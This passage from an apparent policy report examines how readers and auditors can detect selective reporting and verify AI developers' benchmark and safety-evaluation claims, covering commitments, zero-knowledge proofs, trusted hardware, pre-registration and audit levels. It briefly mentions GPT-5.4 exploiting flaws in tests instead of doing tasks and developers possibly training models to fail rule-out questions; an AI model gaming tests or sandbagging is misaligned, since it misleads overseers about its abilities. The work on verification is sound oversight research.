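The site, now called Arena, updated its policy in April 2026 but still gives companies the results for their private variants in confidence. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private score and suggested limiting each company to three variants at a time. Willison also thought the operators' first reply missed the point about unpublished scores, which could show how successful companies were at building useful models. The new rules address lucky scores, but readers still can't see how many variants a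 company tried.

### Comparing one release with the next

Few tests have a public website that outsiders can query in this way, so readers usually have to compare documents. They can list every benchmark a developer or its rivals have used before and check which are missing from the new release. Chan found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's post for Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 on the other four, but he couldn't tell from the omission alone.

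A developer may have a good reason to drop a benchmark, such as errors in it. For example, the research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Yet Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 launch announcements came after this report. If a developer says it dropped a benchmark because of errors, readers should check whether it kept others with similar faults.

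The omissions become more informative if someone runs the missing tests. Suppose a developer drops four of ten benchmarks, and an outsider then finds that the new model trails its main rival on five of the ten, including all four that were dropped. If the developer had picked the four at random, all of them would be among those five only about 2% of the time (5 of 210 possible sets). This is much stronger evidence of selective reporting than the omissions alone, though the four tests might have something else in common, such as involving images, which the developer may not consider important for that model.

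Readers can also compare the launch post with the system card, since a company wants high scores in the first and often low ones in the second. A good place to start is with differences in how the company ran the tests. Chan found that OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test, using prompts that told the model to reason step by step, but compared it with rivals' scores obtained without such prompts. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned its method in a caption. Anthropic had earlier compared Claude 3 with scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023, although newer versions of GPT-4 were available when it made the comparison.

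The same check works for safety arguments, although these examples come from launch posts. If a company advertises a model's scientific skill with results that relied on web search and many attempts, then argues that the model lacks a dangerous scientific skill after testing it once without tools, readers should ask for both results under both conditions. A difference between a launch post and a safety report isn't suspicious in itself, because launch posts are for customers and a test of office work, for example, may not belong in a safety report.

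### GPT-5.4 Pro and the missing report

Sometimes the whole report for a model is missing. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published capability scores for Pro, including 83.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%. They could find no public safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

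They had noticed the pattern by accident. While evaluating another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and got surprisingly high scores. When they looked for safety results to compare, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro didn't have its own system card either.

The post was corrected after a reader challenged it. OpenAI had released Pro versions without separate cards since at least o3-pro, and other people had already complained about it. Pro was also probably not a separate model. The reader thought it was the Thinking model with scaffolding that ran several attempts and chose the best. The reader suggested that OpenAI probably reasons that if a model is safe even when attackers build their own scaffolding around it, it is also safe with OpenAI's.

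The correction weakens the claim that OpenAI released an untested model, but readers of the GPT-5.4 card still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested the Pro version on biology, as it had for GPT-5. Running several attempts in parallel can greatly increase what a model achieves. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it tested Pro because parallel attempts can raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold. For GPT-5.4, it may have tested Pro without publishing the results, or it may have tested Thinking hard enough to cover Pro.

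Mahajan and the co-author propose that a team of one to three people run a standard set of safety tests whenever a company releases a major model without an adequate card. This would provide evidence that document comparisons can't. But a low score could wrongly seem to confirm a claim that the model lacks a capability, because the model may have refused the questions or the team may have prompted it less skilfully than its developer did. A high score is more informative, though it might come from an updated model or a larger computing budget. The $6,000 mistake shows how easily a team can test the wrong version.

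### Score databases and changelogs

A database of published scores makes missing results easier to find. Evaluation Cards, the documentation project that drew on STREAM, runs such a database, covering thousands of models. It shows which results come from the developer and which from third parties, whether anyone could reproduce a score, which areas of risk have results, and whether two scores are comparable. Only about 3% of the scores have complete documentation of how the evaluators ran the test. In an example from the project's guide for policymakers, developers had produced 31% of a leading model's results and third parties the rest.

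The database can reveal that a developer has results for every comparable model except its latest one. A gap could also mean that the project hasn't collected the result yet, that the developer published it under another name, or that nobody ran the test. Anyone who finds a gap should therefore search the original documents before drawing a conclusion. Developers may also forget to include a detail, so the Evaluation Cards guide assumes too much when it treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made". Incomplete documentation isn't suspicious in itself, since 97% of the scores have it.

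Changelogs can explain differences that would otherwise look like selective reporting. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site changed its measure of how reliably models use the command line, which shifted many models' scores. Without this note, someone comparing old and new scores might think the models had changed or that someone had altered the results. A changelog for system cards would be just as useful, for example to explain the differences between the PDF and web versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss card. But a changelog records only what its owner chooses to enter, and it won't include test results that a company never published.

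### How bad the unseen results would have to be

Readers who can't find the missing results can still calculate how bad they would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a developer publishes six tests with an average score of 40 and says a model is dangerous if its average is 50 or more. For the overall average to reach 50, the unpublished scores would have to average:

| Unpublished tests | Average score needed |
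|---|---|
| 3 | 70 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 12 | 55 |

If similar models have never scored above 60 on tests of this kind, three hidden tests probably couldn't overturn the claim, but twelve could. This calculation works only if the average is the right measure. If one score of 50 would show that the model is dangerous, a single hidden test could overturn the claim, however low the published scores are.

Readers can also estimate how many tests a developer would have had to run to get a reassuring score by luck. Suppose a model's true level is 50 and each test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, as before. One test has about a 2.3% chance of giving a score of 40 or less. With ten tests, the chance of at least one such score would be about 21%, and with about 30 tests it would be 50%. A score of 42 would be much less convincing, because the lowest of ten scores would typically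 be about that low.

This calculation can give false reassurance. It assumes that readers know the size of the errors and that the errors are independent. It also doesn't account for faults, such as weak elicitation, that lower every score. Unless the developer registered its tests beforehand, readers also have to guess how many it ran.

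## Verifying results on benchmarks that cannot be published

Those calculations assume that the published scores are correct. Readers could check this by rerunning the tests, but developers may have to hide the questions to avoid contamination or the spread of hazardous knowledge. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older answers. Developers therefore need a way to convince readers that a score is correct without showing them the test.

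### Which parts to hide

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the formula that turns the marks into a score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It keeps the questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

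Other options lie between full secrecy and full publication. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists benchmarks that publish questions without answers, share them only with researchers, or keep changing them. Testing can also compromise secrecy, because a company could keep a copy of a hidden question that an evaluator sends to its model over the internet.

Truong and colleagues base their argument for secrecy on other researchers' economic models, not on experiments with AI benchmarks. In most of these models, people have less reason to game a test when they can't predict exactly how they will be scored. But one group of researchers found that secrecy can make an evaluator's judgements less accurate if the evaluator doesn't know what people believe about the test, an effect called the "price of opacity".

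These models also assume that the evaluator hides the test from the developer. In a safety argument, the developer often owns the test and hides it only from the public, so it could still game the test. In a rule-out evaluation, memorised answers would make the model look more dangerous, which is the safer error. It would be worse if the developer trained its model to fail those questions while leaving it able to answer similar ones. Developers also have little reason to hide the scoring formula, since it gives away no answers, and readers need it to know what result would have counted as dangerous.

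A benchmark's makers can look for contamination by comparing models' results on public and private questions. *GIM* (2026) did this for 47 model configurations and found that ability estimates from the two sets correlated at about 0.97, with no model standing out as better on the public set. This is reassuring about that benchmark, but a leak that helped every model equally would be harder to detect, because the leaked questions could look like easy ones in a statistical fit.

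*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a private test set deals with only one of at least five types of contamination. Another type arises during a run, for example when a model with web access finds the answers online. The benchmark's makers can't rule this out when they release the test, so readers depend on whoever ran the test to report it.

### FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The following month, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the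 benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

Epoch AI first disclosed the funding, which told readers about the conflict of interest but not that OpenAI could see the solutions. It disclosed this access in its January statement, so readers could decide how far to discount the o3 score. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, which was fairer to the mathematicians but did not help verify the score.

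These disclosures also could not show whether OpenAI had used the problems to improve o3, which OpenAI denied. In the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders could not tell if it had.

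The holdout set could provide an independent check, because OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without the solutions. But *bruce's shortform* pointed out that the set didn't yet exist when Epoch AI first described it as a safeguard. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

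The plan had two weaknesses. OpenAI could still hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, and 50 problems are too few to detect inflated scores reliably. Suppose a model would score 25% on its true ability, but access to the solutions raises its score on the other 250 problems to 35%. Because of random error, this 10-point gap would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time.

### Giving the test to a third party

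The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software under a stricter arrangement. NIST keeps the test images secret, often even after the test ends. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it all on the same images and publishes the error rates. Readers can be fairly sure that no company tuned its software to the images or miscalculated its own score.

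They still have to trust NIST to choose suitable images and mark the results correctly. A company could submit a different version from the one it sells, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. An outside evaluator may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private tests of AI models and also supplies training data to AI developers. If the training data resembles the test questions, its clients' models could gain an unfair advantage.

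### Inspecting a random sample

A developer that keeps its own test can let a reviewer inspect part of it. The developer first fixes the full list of questions. The reviewer then draws a random sample and reads each sampled question with its answer key, the model's answer and the mark. The reviewer must draw the sample because the developer could pick its best questions.

If 5% of the questions are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than 5% of the questions are faulty. This calculation assumes a very large benchmark. For a benchmark of 300 questions, 15 of them faulty, the chance is about 3.2%.

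But reviewers don't recognise every fault. If they miss half, the chance of finding nothing wrong in a large benchmark rises from 4.6% to about 22%. A few faulty questions can also change the result when a score is close to a threshold. If a model is two points below it, faults in 2% of the questions could be enough, and the reviewer would need a clean sample of about 150 questions to rule out that fault rate with similar confidence.

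### Committing to the test in advance

Sampling works only if the developer can't change the questions afterwards. A cryptographic commitment prevents this:

1. The developer puts the questions, answer key and scoring code into a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint before testing the model.
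4. Later, it gives the file to a reviewer, who calculates the fingerprint again and checks that it matches.

If the fingerprints match, the reviewer can be confident that the file is the same, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a good hash function. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the fingerprint. Without it, a computer could quickly hash every possible answer key for ten questions with four options each, since there are only about a million.

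The developer can also hash each question separately, with its own random number, and combine the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal a single question and prove that it belonged to the original set. A reviewer can then check a random sample without seeing the rest of the test.

A commitment shows only that the file hasn't changed. The questions may still be bad, and the developer may have reported the wrong score. The developer could also commit to ten tests and later reveal only the one with the best result.

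*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's calculations. The company commits to every intermediate value in a run and reveals only a few for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. But a single check covers only a few values, so it might miss a change to a small part of the calculation.

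### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct while keeping its inputs secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could use such proofs for benchmark scores. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and translates the model into arithmetic steps that the proof can cover. The developer then runs the benchmark and proves that a model with that hash gave each answer. These proofs can be combined into one that confirms the score without revealing the answers. A user can later ask the developer to prove that a particular reply came from the same model.

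The proof establishes that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions. If the questions are secret too, South and colleagues call the result "information-free in a vacuum". A model might score 20% because it lacks a dangerous skill or because the questions are impossible. A published hash of the questions would at least show whether two models were tested on the same ones. The proof also can't show that the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, since a test run with little effort can still have a valid proof.

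Such proofs used to take too long for large models. South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with only 250,000 parameters. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and concludes that the approach was still impractical.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a much faster prototype called FlashProve, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system. The table compares the two systems' published results, though the results come from different models and hardware.

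| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost in processor time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
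| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proving 300 benchmark answers of that length would cost about $19 and take one processor just under eight hours. A developer could easily afford this before a release. Proofs for longer tasks are much harder, though. Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens on one biology task, about 60 times the longest text that Solberg tested.

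Both systems also prove the result of a modified model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. On two standard benchmarks, his versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. Even a difference that small could decide the result for a model near a threshold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve also doesn't cover replies generated with random sampling, which many models normally use.

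Solberg says that FlashProve would treat a truncated reply as a short one and so accept it. He has an interest in finding faults in a competing system, but this fault would matter in a rule-out evaluation. A developer could cut off the model's answers, record a low score and still have valid proofs, so a reviewer would need to check that the answers were complete.

FlashProve may be more useful for confirming which model an evaluator has tested, which Infobae lists among the uses Anthropic suggests. If the proofs for the evaluator's test and a customer's reply match the same commitment, the test results and the reply came from the same model, so the developer hasn't given the evaluator a special version.

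### Running the test in trusted hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The developer and the auditor can then run a test without showing each other the model or the questions:

1. The protected area starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement confirming which software is running.
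2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The software runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model, questions and code, and the software publishes the record in a public log.
5. When a user later sends a prompt, the same kind of hardware can confirm that the reply came from the audited model.

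This protects both sides' secrets and shows that the stated model got the stated result, but not that the test was any good. Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Repeating the test on another manufacturer's hardware could reduce this dependence, but the model or questions could also leak from each additional system.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but the ratio appears to be about 48 based on their own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The lower figure seems to come from comparing an ordinary processor, without the protection, with a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on newer graphics processors that support protected execution.

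Their model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the protected area, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. They attribute the difference to compression and a shorter context. In an inability argument, a verified score that is 7.5 points too low could be worse than an unverified score for the model the company sells.

### Tests the developer left out

None of these methods would reveal tests that the developer ran but didn't report, so a verified score can still be misleading. To prevent this, the developer has to say which tests it will run before it sees the results, and someone has to keep a complete record of the tests it runs.

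A registered plan would list the tests, the model versions, the amount of elicitation effort and the number of attempts. It would also state how the developer will combine the scores, when it may drop a question and what result would count as dangerous. The developer could file the plan with an outside body, or publish a hash of it if the contents are sensitive. An outside body is better, because it can see whether a developer has registered several plans and used only one.

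Clinical trials have a similar problem, since researchers can measure many outcomes and publish only those that favour a treatment. Researchers therefore register their main outcomes in advance, but this helps only if someone compares the plan with the published paper. The COMPare project made this comparison for trials in leading medical journals. It looked for registered outcomes that were missing and for new ones added without explanation, then wrote to the journals asking for corrections. A similar project for AI could compare registered test plans with system cards.

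Such a project couldn't have checked OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss, because the company kept them private. OpenAI could have proved that it set them beforehand by publishing a dated hash and showing the thresholds only to a reviewer.

Registered rules also have to be clear. *Benchmark Contamination* asked two outside readers to apply a fixed manual to AI documents. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a single reader who repeated the task reached 0.84. Two people could honestly apply a registered rule such as "drop faulty questions" and get different scores.

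The second part of the solution is a log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones. Each entry can contain the hash of the previous entry, so that nobody can delete one unnoticed. But this can't reveal a run that the developer never entered. An auditor could look for those by picking computing jobs at random from the developer's billing records and checking that they appear in the log. If 5% of the testing jobs are missing from the log, a sample of 60 will reveal at least one about 95% of the time. But if the developer has hidden a single damaging run among 1,000 jobs, a sample of that size has only a 6% chance of including it.

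Trusted hardware could do better for a particular test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer never sees the questions, so it can't practise on them elsewhere, and every completed run goes into the public log. If the developer tried five versions of a model, readers would see five entries with different hashes. The hardware should also record the start of each run, in case someone stops the run before the result appears. The log still wouldn't reveal tests the developer ran on its own computers.

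One objection is the amount of work involved, because developers run huge numbers of small tests while training a model. A computer can log these automatically, but staff would have to explain any that look worrying. It would be reasonable to require explanations only for tests of dangerous capabilities, as long as the auditor can see the whole log and question how the developer classified each test.

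A developer may also finish a model only days before release, while still improving the prompts and tools for testing it. The plan can allow for this by specifying a procedure, such as testing the last three versions before release and reporting the highest score. The developer can amend the plan as long as it dates the changes and keeps the original. Registration is weaker evidence if the developer has already tested an earlier version, because the developer can then guess which tests the new version will fail. The plan should include those earlier results.

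Finally, some of the best tests come from unexpected discoveries. If a model does something alarming during a routine test, the developer should investigate at once, even though it did not register the investigation in advance. The report can label such tests as unplanned, and readers should consider whether the results raise or reduce concern about the model. A developer has little reason to go looking for bad news about its own model, so an unplanned test that reveals a danger deserves to be taken seriously. Readers should be more suspicious when an unplanned test clears a model after a registered one has raised concern, as with Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey on Opus 4.6.

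## What reviewers propose that developers disclose

A registered plan and a complete log of tests would make it hard for a developer to hide an unfavourable result. Most general proposals on disclosure are less demanding. Some would have developers or evaluators report more about each test. Others would leave much of the evidence private but have someone outside the company examine it. The proposers include AI developers and organisations that could be hired as auditors, so many of them have an interest in the rules they suggest.

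### Standard forms for test results

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for developers to fill in when they release a model. The researchers work at universities in Copenhagen, Zurich, Barcelona and Linz and have no obvious commercial stake in the scores, though they naturally want people to adopt their format. The form is separate from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards* database.

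On the proposed form, the developer lists the languages and types of input it tested. For each benchmark, it gives the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the scoring metric, the score without worked examples in the prompt, and any scores with other kinds of prompt. Safety tests have their own section. The public would see which benchmarks the developer reported and how it prompted the model, but the form has no field for why the developer chose those benchmarks or what it compared the model with.

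Dhar and colleagues want developers to fill in a card reporting whatever tests they have run, but they don't require the card to be complete, and nobody checks it. A completed card could therefore leave out the model's worst result.

Dhar and colleagues' sample card, for the open model OLMo 2, also shows how a short form can hide a weakness. Its safety section has a single score of 80.6, which combines six datasets. If the datasets count equally, the model might have scored about 80 on all six, or 92 on five and about 24 on the other. Dhar and colleagues criticise composite benchmarks for obscuring what a score measures. Giving each dataset its own row would solve the problem.

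### Advice for outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers reports that outside evaluators write about AI models, many of them OpenAI's. It recommends that evaluators say whether a test estimates the most a model can do, compares several systems or measures how well safeguards hold up. Each purpose needs a different setup. To compare systems, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To estimate the most a model can do, they should give it the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably use.

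In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do, which means a developer can't use it to rule out a dangerous capability.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to report any successes they disqualified. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. It lowered the estimate to about six hours after excluding cases in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The correction may be right, but readers of an inability argument need to know about it because it more than halves the estimate.

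OpenAI doesn't ask evaluators why they chose a test or which other tests they or the developer ran. It asks for other details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but doesn't say who would judge those concerns. It also asks people who test its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding product. This is sensible, since customers are likely to use Codex, but it gives OpenAI some influence over how outsiders test its models.

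The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to survey the available benchmarks, document what each one measures, justify their choice and acknowledge what it doesn't cover. It also advises evaluators who change their prompts or scoring between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. They want to encourage people to adopt AI, and they present reliable testing as a way to do this.

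A published record of this kind would show which benchmarks an evaluator had considered and rejected. But the guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, and a developer with its own internal benchmarks could ignore it. An evaluator could also document its choices without publishing them.

### Reviews that a company commissions

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit and draws on the expertise of its member firms. Its August 2025 report explains how those firms use outside assessors. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider checks the developer's work by rerunning tests, examining the methods or reviewing the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses different methods, such as its own tests or attempts to get past the model's safeguards. Outsiders can also supply expertise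 that the developer lacks, but then they are helping with the developer's assessment instead of checking it.

The Frontier Model Forum says that someone reviewing the whole argument should look for faults such as "selective use of supportive data". Yet it also says developers should give assessors only the minimum information necessary. An assessor can't notice that a developer has dismissed contrary results if the developer doesn't share them. When assessors rerun tests, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This saves time, but they may overlook a test on which the model scored comfortably low because the developer made little effort.

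A robustness assessment can show that a model is more capable than its developer claims, but not whether the developer chose its evidence selectively. The Forum describes what its members do or are considering and doesn't set standards. The developer decides when to involve an assessor and how much to show them.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower check, in which an outsider examines whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Its authors include people from METR, one of the organisations they suggest could carry out these reviews.

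A compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework itself is good. A reviewer can check whether a company ran the particular tests it promised to run before each release, but almost any selection could satisfy a promise to run "appropriate" tests. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing such vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

The proposed reviews vary in thoroughness. In the least thorough, an accounting firm looks at material such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but not what it found. In the most thorough, an accounting firm works with technical experts, examines internal records and interviews staff. The company then publishes a summary, gives important stakeholders the details in private and delays some of its plans until it complies in the most important areas.

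### AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", so an assessment based only on published documents wouldn't count as an audit.

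The proposal has nearly 50 authors, who don't necessarily agree with all of it. Some work for organisations that could get more business if audits became common, such as the AI testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions, and the AI Underwriting Company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because testing one model can give a misleading impression, a problem they call "portfolio blindness". For example, a company might show an auditor its safest product while its staff use a riskier internal version.

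They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that major investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length | Cost | When feasible | Independence |
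|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Already | Auditor discloses conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Accredited auditor with several sources of income; waiting periods for staff moving between auditor and developer |
| AAL-3: high | Several years, ongoing | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Several accredited auditors, none dependent on one client; an oversight body can inspect the audit |
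| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Several independently chosen teams; probably government involvement |

At every level, the auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope the company will hire it again. They want research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

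### One inability claim at four levels

An imaginary case makes the levels easier to compare. A developer argues that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack on its own because it averages 38% on eight internal benchmarks, below the danger threshold of 50%. But the developer ran twelve benchmarks. The model averaged 80% on the four the developer left out, so its average on all twelve was 52%.

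In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor tests several versions of the model, with and without safeguards, and sees a limited number of internal documents. For everything else, the auditor relies mostly on what the developer says. The auditor's own hacking tests might show that the model is dangerous, which would refute the developer's conclusion but wouldn't reveal the four missing benchmarks. If they didn't, the auditor could say only that a few weeks of testing had found no evidence of the capability.

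At AAL-2, the auditor also sees samples of logs, records of decisions and some of the model's internal outputs, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. The auditor interviews staff and reruns some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues say an audit at this level can detect cherry-picked results. But rerunning any of the eight published benchmarks would only confirm its score. The auditor would have to learn about the other four from the records or from staff.

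Suppose five of the 40 people who work on testing know about the missing benchmarks, and the auditor interviews eight of the 40 at random. The auditor has a 69% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If each of the five would mention the benchmarks only half the time, the auditor's chance of hearing about them falls to about 42%. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or have a financial interest in the company's success. A complete log of tests would give the auditor a much better chance of finding the missing benchmarks.

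An auditor at AAL-3 has access to the model's internal workings, continuous access to staff messages about safety, and authority to examine anything they consider important. An auditor who followed the testing as it happened would probably notice that four benchmarks were missing from the final argument. Brundage and colleagues illustrate AAL-3 with an auditor who confirms that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Records of computing power might be less useful than expected for finding missing benchmarks, because running a benchmark usually takes far less computing power than a major training run and could easily fall below that limit.

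An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it. The auditor uses logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, unannounced inspections, several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think such an audit could detect selective disclosure, although they accept that it might miss an entirely new way of cheating. Even if the auditor found all twelve benchmarks, it would still have to judge whether they resemble real cyberattacks.

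A company could refuse access for any of these audits. Brundage and colleagues say that if it does so without good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The audit report should also state what the auditor couldn't examine and why.

### A combined checklist

The checklist below combines these proposals with the recommendations from the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case and with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

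| What to disclose | Who proposes it | What no proposal clearly requires |
|---|---|---|
| All tests run | Nobody | **A full list from the developer, including abandoned and unpublished tests** |
| Reasons for including and excluding tests | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for outside evaluators | **The developer's reason for dropping a test after seeing the result** |
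| Comparator and date | STREAM and the DeepMind reviewers, for human baselines; OpenAI, for equal test conditions | **The date when the developer chose the comparator** |
| Elicitation | OpenAI, STREAM and the DeepMind reviewers; Dhar and colleagues, for prompts only | – |
| Sensitivity to other reasonable choices | OpenAI, for budgets and disqualified successes; International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for changes in method | **The result with a different benchmark basket or comparator** |
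| Withheld evidence and its role | The DeepMind reviewers; Brundage and colleagues, for information excluded from an audit | – |
| Reviewer's access and editorial rights | Brundage and colleagues, who cite the AEF-1 standard | – |

The AI Evaluator Forum recommends AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. The standard covers who carried out the evaluation, what they could access and any limits on what they could publish.

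The proposals cover how to run and describe a test much better than they cover how a developer chooses among tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors pre-register their tests, but this would lock in only the auditors' choices, not those the developer had already made.

The imaginary developer could disclose the missing items in three sentences: "We ran twelve benchmarks and excluded four after seeing the results because we considered their tasks unrealistic. We set the 50% threshold before testing. The average on all twelve is 52%." Readers might agree that the four benchmarks were unrealistic, but they would know that the conclusion depended on excluding them.

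### Competitors, lay readers and box-ticking

One objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors. A list of internal tests might reveal what a company is building, especially if it has recently started testing a new kind of product. Limiting the list to tests of dangerous capabilities would reduce this problem. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that no single auditor sees everything. They acknowledge that companies that share an auditor may still worry about information leaking between them.

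Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They don't say how many of these involved reviewers, or how many third parties had access without causing an incident, so the figure is weak evidence of how risky a review would be. They also point out that reviews can improve security by finding weaknesses.

Disclosing some details could also help people cause harm. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out disclosure principles for evaluators, including developers. The UK AI Security Institute summarises it as a case for maximum transparency that still allows "selective disclosure", meaning withholding dangerous details such as data on biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues use the same phrase for a form of deception. A developer can avoid misleading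 readers by following the DeepMind reviewers' advice to state what it has withheld and why it matters.

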